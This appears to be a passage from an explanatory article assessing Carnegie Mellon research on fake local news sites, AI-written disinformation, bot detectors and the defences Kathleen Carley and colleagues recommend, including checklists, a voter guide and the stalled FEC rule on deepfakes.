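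The researchers also conclude that ads led people to share the sites more in Facebook groups. Their evidence is a trend line across domains. Its *R*² is 0.35, meaning that ad spending accounts for about a third of the variation in group posts. This doesn't show that the ads caused the sharing, since an organisation may choose to advertise sites that people already share. Star, a right-leaning network with no known ads, received about half of the group posts in the data.

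The paper treats group posts as a sign that the stories spread naturally among local people. In Williams' article for CMU, Ng calls the groups "a great proxy for the local populace", but the press office describes the posts as a tactic of the organisations. Both could be true, as the researchers didn't identify who posted the links.

### What the ad data leave open

Carley's comments on the sites are more about trust than technology. In Williams' article, she said the sites mix local information that doesn't require a journalist, such as sports scores, with national stories that look local "because they put a picture of someone local into it". In a public guide to spotting the sites, Lepird and Carley (2024) warned that the organisations were "spending millions" to get into people's newsfeeds. Advertising data support this, with about $2.8 million spent by the end of 2023.

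None of this requires an LLM. *Non-credibility scores* (Lepird, Ng and Carley, 2024) describes sites that fill their pages with automated algorithms and data feeds, and a program can turn a weather feed into a local story without generative AI. AI has since made such outlets "easier, faster and cheaper" to build and market, according to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024). That is plausible, but the advertising study can't confirm it because the researchers did not test who or what wrote the articles. The CMU press office's remark that more AI-written stories now pass as human work therefore needs other evidence.

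Researchers at the Missouri School of Journalism found that pink slime is low in quality, but not because of political bias, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *The surprising truth about 'pink slime' journalism*. The CMU team looked at political ads, where partisan material is bound to be prominent, so its results don't show what else the sites publish.

Readers may well like fake local news sites. In an experiment described in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert*, 46% of participants who received no advice preferred an algorithmically generated site to a real local news site. Far fewer people visit such sites in practice. An earlier study that Lepird and colleagues cite found that at least 3.7% of American adults visited one around the 2020 election.

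The advertising data don't show how anyone voted. The closest evidence Lepird and colleagues cite is an experiment with Facebook ads in Texas during the 2018 midterms. Only one set of ads, about abortion rights and women's healthcare in a competitive district, significantly raised turnout. Those were openly political ads, and nobody has run a comparable test with ads that pose as local news.

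## What defences does Carley recommend, and how well do they hold up?

Carley and her colleagues have written advice for readers, voters and lawmakers, and built detectors and training exercises for specialists. Their advice on checking who published a story has held up better than their advice on spotting AI writing. Congress and federal regulators have done little of what Carley and her colleagues hoped for in their voter guide.

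### Spotting an AI-written story

In October 2023, the IDeaS center published *Signs a Story Was Created by Generative AI*, a one-page checklist by Lepird, Hicks and Carley with eight questions about a story's images and wording. The checklist doesn't explain why each sign suggests AI, but the likely reasons are easy to infer.

| Sign | Likely reasoning | What else it would flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
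| Objects or people defy physics | Image generators copy how things look, not how they work | Clumsy photo editing |
| Images lack licensing | An AI image has no photographer to credit | A small paper's own uncredited photos |
| A watermark | Some AI companies mark their output | Stock photos marked by an agency |
| Mostly common words such as "the" | Language models favour likely words | Plain writing |
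| No typos | Models rarely misspell | Anything an editor has checked |
| Excessive repetition | Older models often reused words | Speeches and slogans |
| Stilted, choppy prose | Older models lost the thread between paragraphs | Hurried writers, or people using a second language |
| High score on an AI detector | Software may find patterns that readers miss | Human text that resembles the detector's AI examples |

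Clean copy counts against a story on this list, and so does clumsy copy, so human writers can fail either way. A sign helps only if it is much more common in AI-written stories than in human ones:

odds of AI after seeing the sign = odds before × *P*(sign | AI) / *P*(sign | human)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI wrote 20% of the stories in someone's newsfeed, and that 95% of the AI stories and 80% of the human-written ones have no typos. A story without typos would then have a 23% chance of being AI-written, only slightly above the original 20%. A leftover note from the model, like the ones DCWeekly's operators forgot to delete, would be almost conclusive evidence of AI authorship, but the checklist doesn't include it.

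Readers are supposed to be wary if they answer yes to the checklist's questions, but it gives no minimum number of yes answers. If each sign independently appeared in 10% of human-written stories, 57% of those stories would show at least one.

The advice on images was already going out of date when it was published. Brennan Center's *How to Detect and Guard Against Deceptive AI-Generated Election Information* (2024), from a US law and policy institute, discourages voters from looking for visual errors because generators keep getting better at avoiding them. The image generator Midjourney became much better at drawing hands in mid-2023, months before the CMU checklist came out. Yet in September 2024, Skeet and Pelissero's *How to avoid AI-enhanced attempts to manipulate the election* still told voters to look for missing fingers. An obviously impossible picture is still a good reason for doubt,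 but a lack of visible errors doesn't show that a picture is real.

Repetition and choppy prose are also much less useful as clues now, because current models write fluently. In the Reddit experiment, the most accurate participants relied on excessive politeness and a lack of slang, neither of which is on the list. Those clues may stop working too, since an operator can ask a model to be rude.

Detection software doesn't solve the problem. The Brennan Center warns that deepfake detectors have limited accuracy, which will probably rise and fall as generators improve. AI-text detectors have the same weakness, and readers can't tell from a score alone how often the program is wrong. A watermark from an AI company is better evidence when present, but many tools don't add one, and people can remove some of them.

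Even a perfect checklist would show only whether a person or an AI wrote a story, not whether the story is true. An AI-written weather report may be accurate, and people wrote false stories long before LLMs.

### Checking the source

In the companion list, *Signs of Disinformation*, Lepird, Hicks and Carley (2023) deal with falsehood directly. They ask whether the website has a record of spreading disinformation, whether a fact-checking site rates the story false, whether it links to a known conspiracy story and whether the author field is blank. They also ask whether the story matches the reader's own point of view. A match is only a reason to slow down, since true stories can also match the reader's view. This question fits Carley's remark in Murrysville that people have more trouble recognising a bot that agrees with them.

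The fact-check question is the most useful because it tests the claim itself, however well it is written. But a new story may not have a fact-check yet. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* also notes that fact-checks on social media often don't reach the people most vulnerable to misinformation, who may not look for them.

*Signs of Pink Slime News* (Lepird and Carley, 2024) lists signs of fake local news that follow from its business model. A company running hundreds of sites saves money by having no local reporters, filling in headlines from datasets and reusing stock images. It does not need a paywall if its backers want influence rather than subscribers. The missing paywall is the weakest sign, because many public broadcasters and nonprofit newsrooms are also free.

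Generative AI makes several of these signs easier to hide. An LLM can vary the headlines, and an image generator can replace the repeated stock photos. Checking only whether a story has an author would not have exposed the Iranian operation, which used seven fake journalists. Readers now need to check whether the reporter exists anywhere outside the site, which takes longer.

A chatbot's answer may offer none of these clues, since it can repeat a false claim without showing the website or author it came from. The Brennan Center tells voters to get election information from election offices' websites, not from chatbots. The CMU lists don't cover this.

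### Do such tips improve judgement?

The three handouts cite no trials of their advice. They resemble "prebunking", which tries to prepare people before they meet a false story. The best-known form of prebunking is inoculation. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* describes this as warning people that manipulation is coming and refuting a weakened version of it beforehand. The handouts list warning signs but include no sample falsehoods to refute, so even good results for inoculation wouldn't show that a checklist works.

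Tips can also make people distrust the truth. The Brennan Center warns that too much analysis of ordinary images and videos gives bad actors a chance to discredit real ones. A politician caught on a genuine recording could point to an odd shadow and call it AI. According to the review that Simon and Altay cite, people already tend to be too suspicious of true news. A list that flags clean, plainly written articles could add to the problem, though nobody has measured whether these handouts do.

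### The 2024 voter guide

Carnegie Mellon University's *A Responsible Voter's Guide to Generative AI in Political Campaigning*, which Carley wrote with colleagues, advises voters to step back from shocking content and examine its claims and source, to question candidates about their use of generative AI, and to ask their representatives for stronger regulation. The guide names no authors, so its proposals are the group's and not specifically Carley's.

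The first piece of advice works whether or not AI made the content. The guide also explains, as the checklists do not, that much disinformation is innuendo that leads people to a false conclusion, which a fact-checker can't easily rate false. The guide's tone is less helpful, with one section headed "Deception on steroids!". *Don't Panic (Yet)* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

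Carnegie Mellon University's *Questions you should ask your candidates about GenAI* is more specific. Voters can ask who in the campaign enforces its AI policy, how it will disclose AI content and what it will do if a group of supporters spreads AI-made falsehoods. They can also ask for a public promise not to deceive people with AI. A candidate has something to lose by breaking that promise, but an anonymous bot operator or a foreign government does not.

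A template letter from Carnegie Mellon University asks Congress to require campaign material to flag AI content clearly, create a faster way to prosecute people who misuse AI in campaigns, and pay for anti-disinformation lessons in schools. The guide itself notes that the First Amendment's protection of most political speech is an obstacle.

### What happened to the promised guardrails?

The guide named three possible protections. One was a rule on deepfakes from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked for a rule in July 2023, and the commission received more than 2,000 comments. In September 2024 it voted not to begin rulemaking, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It declared that the existing ban on fraudulent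 misrepresentation is "technology neutral" and so already covers AI.

That ban is narrow. It bars candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and it bars anyone from posing as a campaign to ask for money. A deepfake from an anonymous account with no link to a campaign and no request for money appears to fall outside both parts. The *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* called the decision an important bipartisan step. In Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, co-president Robert Weissman had accused the commission of preparing to "punt" on a simple request.

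The commission soon lost the power to enforce even this. It needs four members to act and has had too few since April 30, 2025, according to the FEC. By October that year it had two. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* reports that without a quorum the commission can't investigate, issue fines or write rules. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reports that it still couldn't enforce the law weeks before the 2026 midterms. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate on December 1. Confirming both would give the commission the four members it needs to act.

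Federal legislation, another source of hope in the guide, hasn't got much further. The AI Ads Act would ban using AI to fraudulently misrepresent candidates, and would drop the condition that the misrepresentation be damaging. Adam Schiff first introduced it in the House in the 2023–24 Congress, and he and Ro Khanna had to reintroduce it in July 2026, according to *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026). The guide described a growing bipartisan group, but both sponsors are Democrats. States have moved faster, and 30 already have similar laws. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a separate bill, not specific to elections, that would make platforms remove deepfakes that the person shown hasn't licensed.

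The last source of hope in the guide was AI companies' voluntary pledge to mark AI content. In May 2024 the Brennan Center found large gaps in how companies were doing this. Several had signed up to a shared standard for recording where a file came from, but Meta and Google were not yet applying such standards consistently. Many open-source tools don't apply them or let users switch the markings off. Operators who want to deceive people will choose those tools, so the labels will mostly appear on content from honest users.

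### Keeping bot detectors up to date

Bot detectors also need maintenance. Carley has said that her team must rebuild its detectors for each new platform, and they go out of date even on a familiar one. *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial on the rival detector, explains that bots and humans both change their behaviour, so Botometer needs new training data and features. Results from different versions are usually not comparable. If a new version finds more bots, researchers can't tell whether bots have increased or the detector has improved unless they have kept the old posts and run the new version on them.

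Labelled accounts for retraining detectors are scarce, and LLMs make labelling harder because people who can't recognise an AI bot will mislabel it. One response is to rely less on labels. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) describes a detector that performed about as well as the model it builds on while using 40% of the labelled data. Extra labels didn't always help older detectors, apparently because the added accounts differed from those in the test.

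BotHunter's 0.7 cut-off comes from a 2022 study that won Carley's group a best-paper award. The study examines how stable bot scores are, rather than how detectors age. Ng, Dawn Robertson and Carley collected 150 days of data on 5,000 Twitter accounts, ran BotHunter on each day's data and compared five cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75. Ng (2022) summarises the work in *Stabilizing a Supervised Bot Detection Algorithm*.

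Scores became almost constant after 100 days or 400 tweets. When that much data isn't available, the researchers suggest at least 20 days or 40 tweets for a reasonably consistent score. At their recommended cut-off of 0.7, 10 days or 20 tweets is enough for a consistent classification, because a score can move between 0.8 and 0.9 without crossing the cut-off. One account's classification switched between bot and human 19 times, and the researchers suspect that such accounts mix automated and human activity.

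The study gives guidance on how long to watch an account, but not on how often to retrain the detector. It provides only a loose check on accuracy. Within six months Twitter had suspended 13.6% of the accounts, and BotHunter had classified 60% of those as bots. The other 40% aren't necessarily mistakes, because Twitter also suspends humans.

Collecting even 20 tweets per account becomes expensive across millions of accounts now that X charges for data. *Assembling a Multi-Platform Ensemble Social Bot Detector* (Ng and Carley, 2024) partly addresses this with a detector that has a separate classifier for each type of data, so it can still work when some types are missing. Carley spoke to reporters about data access in early 2023, when Twitter was changing its rules. Carnegie Mellon University's press list describes one interview as about how the charges "could kill Twitter as we know it",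 though that wording may not be hers.

### Training analysts on invented data

Synthetic data (artificial posts and accounts) avoids the problem of access. In the last two weeks of March 2025, the CMU team helped run an exercise called TOTO in Orlando, Florida, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Participants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States practised finding disinformation and identifying BEND manoeuvres. For the first time, the exercise used only synthetic data, which CMU created. Participants analysed the posts as they appeared.

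Trainers who invent the data know which accounts are bots and what each campaign is trying to do, so they can mark trainees' answers. With real posts, the trainers would often be guessing too. Inventing the data also lets them stage a crisis that hasn't happened yet, and they don't have to expose real people's posts or pay a platform for them.

Analysts may learn to recognise the simulation rather than real campaigns. CMU's announcement doesn't identify the software behind TOTO, but the word choice of the simulated bots in Ng and Carley's study clearly differed from that of real accounts. An analyst who practised on such bots might look for their oddities and miss a real campaign. The announcement also gives no results, so it offers no evidence that participants improved.

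The same tools could help a propagandist. Software that gives thousands of accounts consistent opinions, storylines and posting habits does much of the planning for an influence operation. The propagandist would still need real accounts and an audience, but could run the posts through a detector and publish only those that passed.

### Asking people to correct each other

Carley is the last of three authors on "A path forward on online misinformation mitigation based on current user behavior", a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 active US social media users. The lead author, King, reports in *Understanding User Behavior in the Fight Against Social Media Misinformation* that people think others should do more about misinformation than they do themselves. The survey counted commenting on a post or messaging its author as high effort, and reporting the post or blocking the author as low effort.

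King calls the gap hypocrisy but also suggests that people may lack time or confidence. The real gap could be wider, since people may exaggerate how often they act. More than 70% of respondents, whatever their party, thought people should counter misinformation from close contacts and correct their own mistakes. Support for content removal or government regulation is not usually this broad.

Respondents were more willing to challenge friends and family than strangers. This limits what the approach can do about bots, which are usually accounts people don't know and can't be persuaded by argument. It could still help when a friend shares what a bot wrote.

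The researchers recommend that platforms prompt users to report false posts. *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, a randomised trial, supports this idea. On-screen prompts moved people from "slightly" to "somewhat to moderately" willing to flag cancer misinformation, but did not affect their willingness to comment. Prompts may therefore increase reports but not the personal corrections that King's respondents say they value. The trial measured only what people said they would do, and cancer is a less partisan subject than an election.

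*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* modelled false stories as infections, using 10.5 million tweets from the 2020 US election. In the model, common measures such as more careful sharing and removing accounts were unlikely to work alone but substantially reduced misinformation when combined. The model predates LLM-powered bots, which could replace removed accounts more cheaply.
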